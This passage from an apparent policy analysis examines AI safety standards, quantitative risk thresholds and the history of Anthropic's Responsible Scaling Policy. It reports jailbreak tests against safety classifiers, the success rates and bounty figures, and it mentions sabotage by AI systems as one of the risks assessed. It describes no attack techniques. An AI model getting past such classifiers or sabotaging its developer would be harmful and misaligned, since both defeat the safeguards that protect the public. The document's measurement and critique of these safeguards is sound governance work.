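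A certificate therefore attests to a management system rather than a level of safety, as with the older ISO 14001 certificates for environmental management. Certification does bring in an outside auditor who can object when a company ignores its own criteria, but the auditor does not judge whether those criteria are strict enough.

### The European standards

Standards have more legal force under the EU's AI Act. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, one written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025, but the first one wasn't listed until October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. That standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management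 for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

That first standard again covers a management system. The Act requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", as Koessler and colleagues note, but it attaches no probability to "acceptable". These standards also apply to high-risk uses, not to frontier models as such. Developers of frontier models have a separate code of practice.

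*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation delayed the Act's main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and set another deadline in August 2028. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

Private bodies write the standards, and industry experts sit on their committees. A committee's choice of wording can decide what a company must do to comply with the law. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about the committees' work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

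### Signs of influence on frontier developers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that standards including ISO 42001 and the NIST framework informed the company's approach. That statement is evidence of influence, but it does not identify a test, safeguard or release decision that would have been different without the standards. The document gives a more direct reason for its existence, which is to explain how OpenAI meets legal obligations in California and the EU.

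Anthropic published its first policy with capability thresholds in September 2023, three months before ISO/IEC 42001 came out, so the standard cannot have been the source of those thresholds. Anthropic obtained a certificate under the standard in January 2025. OpenAI published its first framework in the same month as the standard. The NIST framework is older than both company documents and could have shaped them, but Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that the companies' frameworks generally do not build on the risk-management literature or refer to it.

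None of this shows that a standard delayed a release or led a developer to add a safeguard it would otherwise have skipped. A certificate is also weak evidence that a developer accepted a burden for the sake of safety, because business customers may ask for one and an audit costs little compared with a frontier training run. Comparing certified and uncertified developers would not help much either, because there are so few of each.

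### From a tolerance to pairs of indicators

Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, ask each developer to set the number that the standards omit. They call it a *risk tolerance*, their name for a risk threshold, and it should preferably be expressed as a probability and a severity per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can put a probability on a described event instead. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In principle they think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do, but they want companies to set and publish their own until that happens.

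Tests don't directly measure the yearly probability of harm, so the developer has to translate the tolerance into key risk indicators for the danger and key control indicators for the safeguards. The most important risk indicator is how capable the model is. Others are external to the company, such as growing use of language models by cybercriminals. A control indicator could be how often users get past the model's refusals. Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold, so when the risk indicator reaches a given level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one. If the developer cannot meet the control threshold, it pauses development.

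To derive a pair, the developer first builds a *risk model*, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm. Nuclear and aviation engineers do this by working forwards from an initial event and backwards from a disaster. Experts then estimate how likely each step is. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. For example, they might judge which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks become a test, and a pass corresponds to an agreed estimate of risk, unlike an ordinary benchmark score.

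Once the developer sets the tolerance and the capability level, the risk model gives the minimum performance the safeguards need. Any two of these quantities determine the third. According to the paper, developers in practice have few strong safeguards to choose from, so the main thing they can adjust is the model's capability.

The paper illustrates a finished pair with made-up figures. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain "security level 3" to keep the chance of \$500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. This safeguard is an odd choice because the security levels come from a study of how to protect a model's weights from theft, and they do little to stop a paying customer from using the model to plan an attack. A full set would need at least one pair for each route to the harm.

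Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among the scenarios its models make possible. A company that concentrates on coding might assign more of its budget to cyberattacks and less to other dangers. They also want most of the risk-management work finished before the final training run, when there is less pressure to release and still time to build safeguards. Their proposal also includes process obligations, such as a named owner for each risk, a risk officer who does not make the release decisions, and independent auditors.

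### A worked example

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance per year that criminals use its model to carry out a cyberattack costing more than \$500 million. (All figures in this example are invented.) Its analysts describe one route to that harm.

| Step in the scenario | Invented estimate |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups that try to use the model for such an attack each year | 40 |
| Share of those groups that get past the safeguards | $s$ (to be found) |
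| Increase in a group's chance of getting malware into its target, thanks to the model | 10 percentage points |
| Chance that the malware then spreads before defenders stop it | 25% |
| Chance that the damage exceeds \$500 million | 20% |

Multiplying the steps gives the expected number of such attacks a year:

$$40 \times s \times 0.10 \times 0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.2s$$

At these low levels, the expected number of attacks is almost the same as the chance of at least one. The developer therefore needs $0.2s$ to be no more than 0.01, so $s$ can be at most 0.05. This sets the control threshold: safeguards must stop at least 95% of the groups for any model that passes the tasks experts have matched to a 10-point increase.

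The developer can also use the calculation to set a limit on the model's capability, given the available safeguards. If the best safeguards stop only 90% of groups, the model can add at most 5 percentage points to a group's chance of breaking in without exceeding the developer's tolerance. The developer would have to delay a model that adds 10 points.

The unit of measurement also matters, because the control threshold applies to groups while a safety team usually measures single attempts. Suppose each attempt to get past the safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independent of the others. A group that tries 50 times has about a 5% chance of getting through, which just meets the threshold. A group that tries 500 times has a 39% chance. If a developer reports only the success rate per attempt, readers still need to know how many attempts a group would make.

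The last line of the table is the chance that the damage exceeds \$500 million. Few cyberattacks have ever cost that much, so experts would have little evidence on which to base an estimate. If only this figure varies, the answer changes as follows.

| Estimated chance that damage exceeds \$500 million | Expected attacks a year with no safeguards | Share of groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
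| 1% | 0.01 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.02 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 80% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 98% |

An analyst who believes the 1% figure would conclude that the developer can release the model without safeguards, while one who believes the 20% figure would demand safeguards that stop 19 in 20 groups. Both could be honest and well informed. The table also varies only one of the four estimates. If all four were too low by a factor of three, the true risk would be 81 times the calculated risk.

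### Why risk thresholds should inform and not decide

This sensitivity is the main reason Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mostly to help set capability thresholds. The company models a few of the most important scenarios to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the company's limit. Testers can then check each new model against that level without re-estimating the number of criminals.

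Even then, a company should weigh the estimate alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having a second safeguard in case the first fails. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lax by its own estimate, if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brings large benefits. Allowing for bad estimates is sensible, but the exception for benefits restores some of the discretion that a limit fixed in advance is supposed to remove.

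They do leave room for risk estimates in the release decision. If an estimate is above the threshold, the company could be required to run more tests or to tell its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. These responses are process obligations triggered by an outcome measure. They suit an uncertain estimate better than an automatic ban because a false alarm does less harm.

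Calculating risks also lets a company compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster, not how likely the disaster is. A company that works this way may unintentionally hold its models to a much stricter limit in one field than in another.

Someone still has to choose the limit, and limits vary widely across other industries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the annual limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The scope of a limit matters as much as its size. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. An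 AI developer could do the reverse and divide one danger into many scenarios, each with a limit that looks strict even if the total risk is high. The single budget that Campos and colleagues propose would prevent this, provided that the list of scenarios is reasonably complete.

For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, it makes sense to count only the risk that a new model adds. But if each company's baseline includes its rivals' models, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps rising.

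### False precision, and the reply

Critics object that such calculations make guesses look like measurements. Koessler and colleagues take the objection seriously and warn that a company could use the uncertainty to reach the result it wants "with an added veneer of plausibility". Campos and colleagues accept that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given control threshold keeps risk within the tolerance. In a foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says the world's risk-management frameworks are immature and have few quantitative benchmarks.

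The usual reply is that a company accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down. With the original figures, a developer that released its model with safeguards stopping 90% of groups would accept a risk of about 2% a year, twice its stated tolerance. It would accept the same risk without a stated tolerance, but nobody outside the company would know. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that a written tolerance gives outsiders a fixed point for seeing when a company weakens its standards.

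This is a good argument for publishing the tolerance along with every assumption behind the estimate, but it does not show that the estimate is accurate enough to justify a release. The calculation is more reliable for comparisons, because errors common to both sides cancel out. In the example, halving the share of groups that get through halves the risk, whatever the chance of serious damage is. A developer can therefore use a rough model to choose between two safeguards without knowing much about the absolute risk under either.

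Koessler and colleagues suggest ways to make the estimates harder to manipulate. A company could hire outside assessors and give each of them only one stage of the scenario, so that nobody could control the overall estimate. For a biological attack, separate people would estimate the effect on planning, obtaining the material, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. Regulators could check the company's figures or produce their own, though this would take a lot of expertise. The quality of the outcome measure would then depend on process obligations that determine who makes the estimates.

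Most developers have not yet been precise enough about risk for false precision to be a problem. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers' frameworks, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* partly defines one. It counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or \$1 billion in losses as severe harm, and it commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI also reports that it estimates probability as well as severity. But its risk tiers describe capabilities in words, and it does not state how probable such an incident would have to be for the risk to be unacceptable.

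## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2025

In its first safety framework, Anthropic set capability thresholds and promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. The framework did not state an acceptable probability of disaster either. Between September 2023 and May 2025, Anthropic reported breaking some of the framework's smaller rules, revised it three times, and activated its stronger safeguards for the first time.

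### The first policy

Anthropic (2023) called its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and limited it to catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model causes directly and that would not have happened without it. The policy sorted models into *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens:

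- ASL-1 covered systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 covered Claude 2, Anthropic's current model, and probably its rivals. These models could give some weapons-related information, but not reliably enough to be much more dangerous than a search engine.
- ASL-3 covered any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that succeeded on half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help.
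- Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

Each level had its own safeguards, some required before Anthropic trained a model of that level and others before anyone used the model, including its own staff. For ASL-3, security had to be good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights. Leading experts also had to be unable to extract harmful information after dozens of hours of trying on each dangerous topic. This second requirement is an outcome measure, and Anthropic contrasted it with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming" (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses).

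Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release if it became able to build a more dangerous model before it had the matching safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The process obligations included appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, who would report to the board every quarter, and getting the board's approval for any change to the policy.

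A model can become dangerous between tests, so Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should trigger a warning at about 100. A model that was tested at 99 units and did not trigger the warning would be tested again by 396 units, which is above the warning level but below 600.

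After a warning, Anthropic could resume training either by putting the next level's safeguards in place or by showing that the test had been too cautious and writing a new one. The second option is reasonable, since tests can be wrong, but it allowed Anthropic to replace a test that its own model had just triggered.

### The October 2024 review

After a year, Anthropic checked whether it had followed its own rules. The results, which Anthropic (2026) still carries on the policy's update page, list four shortfalls:

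- The company finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, although an ambiguous clause could be read as requiring an update.
- Some evaluations left out basic methods of *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Examples are asking it to reason step by step and taking the best of several answers.
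- In one domain, the company had not designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, and its methods could not predict a buffer with any confidence.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The late finish was the easiest to detect and mattered least, since the company says it used the extra days to improve the tests. The missing elicitation methods mattered more, because weak prompting can keep a model below a threshold it would otherwise cross. The missing buffer undermined the testing schedule, because testing at every fourfold increase is safe only if the warning comes early enough, and nobody could show that it would in the domain that lacked the buffer.

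Anthropic then changed the rules to fit what it could do. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with a duty to forecast informally how much further training would improve a model's results. This change substituted a process obligation for an outcome measure, and a company can meet that obligation even if its forecasts are poor.

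Outsiders know about these shortfalls only because Anthropic published them. They could not have learned from its other public statements that an evaluation had used weak prompts.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, changed the meaning of "ASL" from a type of model to a set of safeguards. Separate capability thresholds determined which set applied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, lists four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for AI systems that do AI research.

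| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic must then have |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 protection, not yet specified |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 protection against theft, and a written case that the company has reduced the risk from a model with goals of its own to acceptable levels |
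| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 protection against theft, and probably a similar written case |

Only the AI R&D-5 threshold includes a number. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It got this figure by multiplying annual growth factors of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training. A model would cross the threshold if AI progress sped up to two years' growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold. The threshold depends partly on the last of the three factors, which was an informal estimate. Without it, the ordinary rate would be about 12-fold a year and the threshold about 140-fold.

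Version 2.0 also turned the old self-copying threshold into a checkpoint that would lead only to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic no longer thought the abilities on its original list justified ASL-3 safeguards.

The most important change in version 2.0 was to the burden of proof. Under the first policy, a model moved up a level if it triggered tests that Anthropic had specified in advance. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. This is stricter because doubt now leads to more protection, but it also removed the fixed tests that an outsider could have used to check the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough, and they share their decision with the board before release. About once a year, an outside firm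 reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures, but "not substantive outcomes".

Anthropic retained the commitment to pause but added steps before it. If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the company could first use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was theft, delete the weights. It would not train an equally capable model until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

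A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 policy had a much narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state whose reckless development threatened imminent global catastrophe. It had also refused to count rivals' models as part of the background risk, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, conclude that the broader clause made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle.

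Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped the promise to define the evaluations for each level before building models at the level below. Two months later, Anthropic released its first model under ASL-3 protection. By then, the policy described the thresholds that would require ASL-4 protection, but not the protection itself.

### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 showed

Anthropic released two models in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It applied ASL-3 safeguards only to Opus 4. The decision depended on whether either model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, and the tests focused on biological weapons.

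In the most informative test, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

| Group | Average score | Score relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
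| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below the lower limit, and every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. But the groups were small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, with the same score for Opus 4, the ratio would have been 2.86, above the lower limit. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold.

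The upper limit is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that five times a control score of 25% would be 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, no model, however dangerous, could have reached that limit in this trial. Anthropic gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not publish the marking scheme or explain how it derived either figure.

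Other evidence supported caution. Deloitte's specialists questioned Opus 4 over three days and found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon but still performed poorly in others. Some outside testers found Opus 4 different in kind from any model they had tested before. Sonnet 4 performed much like its predecessor.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards. After its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, showed some improvement on weapons-related tasks, Anthropic had decided to use them on the next one. It wanted the protections working before they became necessary, and expected to need practice with them. It kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

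### What Anthropic built, and how well it worked

The main new protection against misuse was a pair of *classifiers*, separate language models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of dangerous content. To train them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, then had a language model generate examples of each. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

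Slower monitoring systems looked for attacks the classifiers had missed. Outside firms searched forums and black markets for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic also offered rewards of \$1,500 to \$26,000 to anyone who reported a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on most dangerous questions in a field.

The company introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. A second person now had to approve each employee's request for access to the weights. Company computers ran only approved software. The company also limited how fast data could leave secure systems. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them and would be easier to catch.

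The policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company could not turn this into a sound numerical target because nobody has real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks. Anthropic instead interpreted the phrase as a duty to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It then took many measurements but did not set a passing score in advance.

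In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got past it on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. At that rate, the top reward for reporting a jailbreak would pay a skilled attacker about \$520 an hour. But Anthropic warned that the classifiers it released were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they could be easier to defeat.

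Automated tests of the release version gave mixed results:

| Test | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Prompts from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 10,000 attempts using known jailbreak methods on 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks collected from an earlier reward programme | 98.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a public set of laboratory questions | 72.3% |
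| WMDP, a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |

The lower figures look worse than they are, because the two public sets leave out the most dangerous questions and Anthropic never meant to block everything in them. Most of the high figures measure performance against attacks the company already knew about, which makes them less reassuring than they seem.

Anthropic also ran a trial with 24 novices, eight each using internet search, an unprotected model, or a protected model with a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, while the unprotected model group did significantly better than both. This suggests that the jailbreak damaged the model's answers. However, a trial this small could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbroken model, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do as much damage.

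Anthropic's most useful estimate was that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would exist on no more than one day in every five to ten, or at most about 73 days a year. Whether this is good enough depends on how an attacker would use the model. Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would keep losing access as the company fixed each jailbreak. Someone who could get everything they needed in a day or two would only have to wait until a jailbreak was available. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against such a person, but considered them a less likely threat.

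The safeguards had moderate drawbacks. Anthropic reported "moderate compute overhead" from running the classifiers. The security standard had anticipated that 5% to 10% of employees would work on security, and 5.2% did. The classifiers also blocked some legitimate questions. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained them on variations of known attacks and cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless questions they blocked in a set of advanced biology problems rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company expected false alarms to affect only a narrow range of ordinary use.

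### The change of 14 May 2025

Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, in what it described as a minor revision. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have continuing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

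Anthropic argued that the extra protection would do little to reduce either of the dangers that ASL-3 addresses. It believed that novices were more likely to get dangerous help through a universal jailbreak than from stolen weights, and that few employees were capable of theft. It also believed that the main danger from a model able to automate research was sabotage of the company from within, which does not depend on theft.

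Critics asked why Anthropic had changed the standard just before it took effect if the company could already meet the old version. They suspected that it would otherwise have been in breach, although they accepted that it might have complied through temporary measures. They also disputed the reasoning for the change. Criminals often break in through an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop an insider may also struggle to stop an outsider who has taken over an insider's computer. The revised standard would also apply to every later model up to the ASL-4 thresholds, by which time the weights would be far more valuable to steal.

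Outsiders could not judge whether the change was minor because they did not know how many employees the exclusion covered. The episode shows that Anthropic could redefine compliance a few days before it had to comply, though it does not prove a breach. It also shows that publishing each revision lets outsiders see such changes but does not prevent them.

### The zone of ambiguity

Most of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 were easy "rule-out" tests, so a high score did not show that the model was dangerous. Showing that takes a harder "rule-in" test, which usually requires an expensive trial with human participants. As models improve, they pass the rule-out tests long before anyone can complete the rule-in tests.

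Epoch AI found that leading models had perfect or near-perfect scores on most public biology tests. Models even outscored expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the experts average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But written tests do not measure whether a novice could do the physical work or get access to a laboratory. Anthropic (2026) called the result a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from its models was low, but could not show that the risk was high either.

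Laboratory trials should help, and Anthropic supported a large one, but its results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. A slow trial can still show that a threshold has been crossed, because if an older model clearly helped novices, a newer and more capable one probably would too. But it can rarely reassure anyone about the latest model, which might help novices even if the older one did not.

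Under the rule on burden of proof, Anthropic had to add safeguards when it could not rule out the danger, so this uncertainty favoured safety. But the company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince rivals and governments to act, and being unable to rule out the danger made a weak case.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

A developer that judges its own models has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so would cost money or force a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic came to see this as a flaw in its policy. Epoch AI suggests, for much the same reason, that evaluations by outside bodies may deserve more trust.

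Anthropic activated the safeguards for Opus 4 even though the model's ratio of 2.53 was below the company's own limit of 2.8, a result it could have presented as a pass. Epoch AI reviewed the evidence and considered the decision largely justified. But the safeguards were ready by then, so declaring that the model might need them was relatively easy.

The AI R&D-4 threshold was harder to assess. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which provided some of what the threshold would have required. Readers could not independently tell whether Anthropic had ruled out the threshold or had preferred not to find it crossed.

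### Whether the policy changed what Anthropic did

Anthropic acted as its policy required when it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold, and released the model with ASL-3 safeguards in place. Since it had decided to use the safeguards before it finished testing, the threshold served more as a deadline for having them ready than as a trigger for adopting them. The company credits the policy with making safeguards a condition of launch and motivating staff to build better classifiers. This is plausible and fits the sequence of events, but Anthropic has the most interest in the policy looking effective.

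Anthropic also accepted burdens it could have avoided, including the extra computing, the blocked questions and the security work. No published evidence shows that Anthropic delayed Opus 4 or withheld it from customers. The company later judged that it had met the standard "at reasonable costs".

Comparisons with other developers suggest, but do not show, that Anthropic's thresholds led it to test more for biological risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of how much a model helps people plan a biological attack. Epoch AI mentions an earlier trial by Meta, and the discrepancy may come from which models the comparison covered. Epoch AI also counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, although it considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4. But OpenAI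 and Google DeepMind had their own frameworks, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of having thresholds from the effect of Anthropic's greater concern about the risk.

The comparison between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 avoids that problem. Anthropic released both models at the same time and required ASL-3 safeguards only for Opus 4, which it could not show to be below the threshold. A cautious company might have protected its most capable model first without a written policy. Still, this is fairly good evidence that the threshold determined where the safeguards applied, in a case where Anthropic was willing to accept the burden. The higher thresholds would have tested the policy under much more demanding requirements, but Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in version 3.0, in February 2026, before it had to meet them.

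## Anthropic's move to public reports and goals, 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0. Until then, the company had promised not to train or release a model capable of causing catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with this promise, but version 3.0 dropped it. Anthropic now commits mainly to publishing reports on risk and setting public goals for itself.

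### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers four dangers: models that help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons, models that help experts develop new types, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. For each, it gives the company's plans and recommendations for the whole industry.

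The recommendations are much stricter than Anthropic's own plans. For automated research, they call for a strong argument that even a developer's chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and for security that could withstand the best-resourced states. Anthropic's plans for the same danger consist of security research, better records, tests and reports. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

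The gap is narrower for known weapons. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. This is a performance standard, but it is based on the company's own past work, and Anthropic does not guarantee that it will be enough against attackers who adapt.

One of two new tools is the *Risk Report*, a public assessment of the overall risk from Anthropic's models and the safeguards around them. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the resulting decisions. If their case relies heavily on the risk that rivals already create, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit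 Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of safety goals, most with target dates. Anthropic says it will openly grade itself against these goals, but that they are "not hard commitments." It may change them, though it promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it.

| Provision | Kind of rule | If Anthropic falls short |
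|---|---|---|
| Publish Risk Reports | Process obligation | It breaks the policy |
| Keep classifiers as robust as the first ones | Safeguard performance | It breaks the policy |
| Meet Roadmap goals | Mostly activities, some with measured results | It must report the failure |
| Hire a third party about once a year to check compliance | Process obligation, limited to procedure | It breaks the policy |
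| Delay development in two defined competitive situations | If-then commitment | It breaks the policy |

The last row describes what remains of the commitment to pause. Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, and to wait until it can too.

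Neither promise applies to a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic worries about most. Anthropic would also struggle to get the evidence, since rivals keep much of their safety work and future models secret.

### The argument over the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, publicly defended the change. In the policy itself, Anthropic presents the case as a collective action problem. According to the policy, if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer study the most advanced models or influence how the industry treats them. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

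The other argument for the change is that it should make Anthropic's risk assessments more candid. Anthropic came to believe that the duty to pause gave it a reason not to find a threshold crossed. If it was right, removing the duty also removes that reason. Readers can check the prediction against what Anthropic has published since.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. The old policy allowed the board to change it, so the rewrite did not breach its rules. But people who had trusted the old policy had good reason to feel misled. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had held back any release. The reasoning for the rewrite also reversed the company's 2023 refusal to excuse its own risks by pointing to rivals' models.

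GovAI's assessment was mixed. Williams and Freund conclude that the 2024 exception for careless rivals already made every commitment conditional. If they are right, version 3.0 removed less protection than the critics suggested. It also made the condition obvious to readers, whereas it had previously been in a footnote.

### Four revisions in under five months

Anthropic kept changing the new policy. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

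| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Reworded the threshold for AI research; added that Anthropic might pause even where the policy did not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapon |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Rewrote the AI research threshold; required Anthropic to disclose redactions; limited who sees the unredacted reports |

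Some of these changes strengthened oversight, but others reduced it. One lets Anthropic share an unredacted report with as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. The policy relies on the employees who see that report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

The May change shows how hard it can be to tell whether a new threshold is stricter. The old threshold applied to a model that could significantly help a team with expert support cause a disaster far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies the threshold to a model that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model can significantly help a team without being able to replace such a specialist, so the capability required is probably higher. But the harm required is lower, since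 the disaster now only has to be comparable to COVID-19.

### What the Risk Reports revealed

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second on 14 August. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), describes the company's position as of 15 July and covers its public models and an unreleased one, "Model 2".

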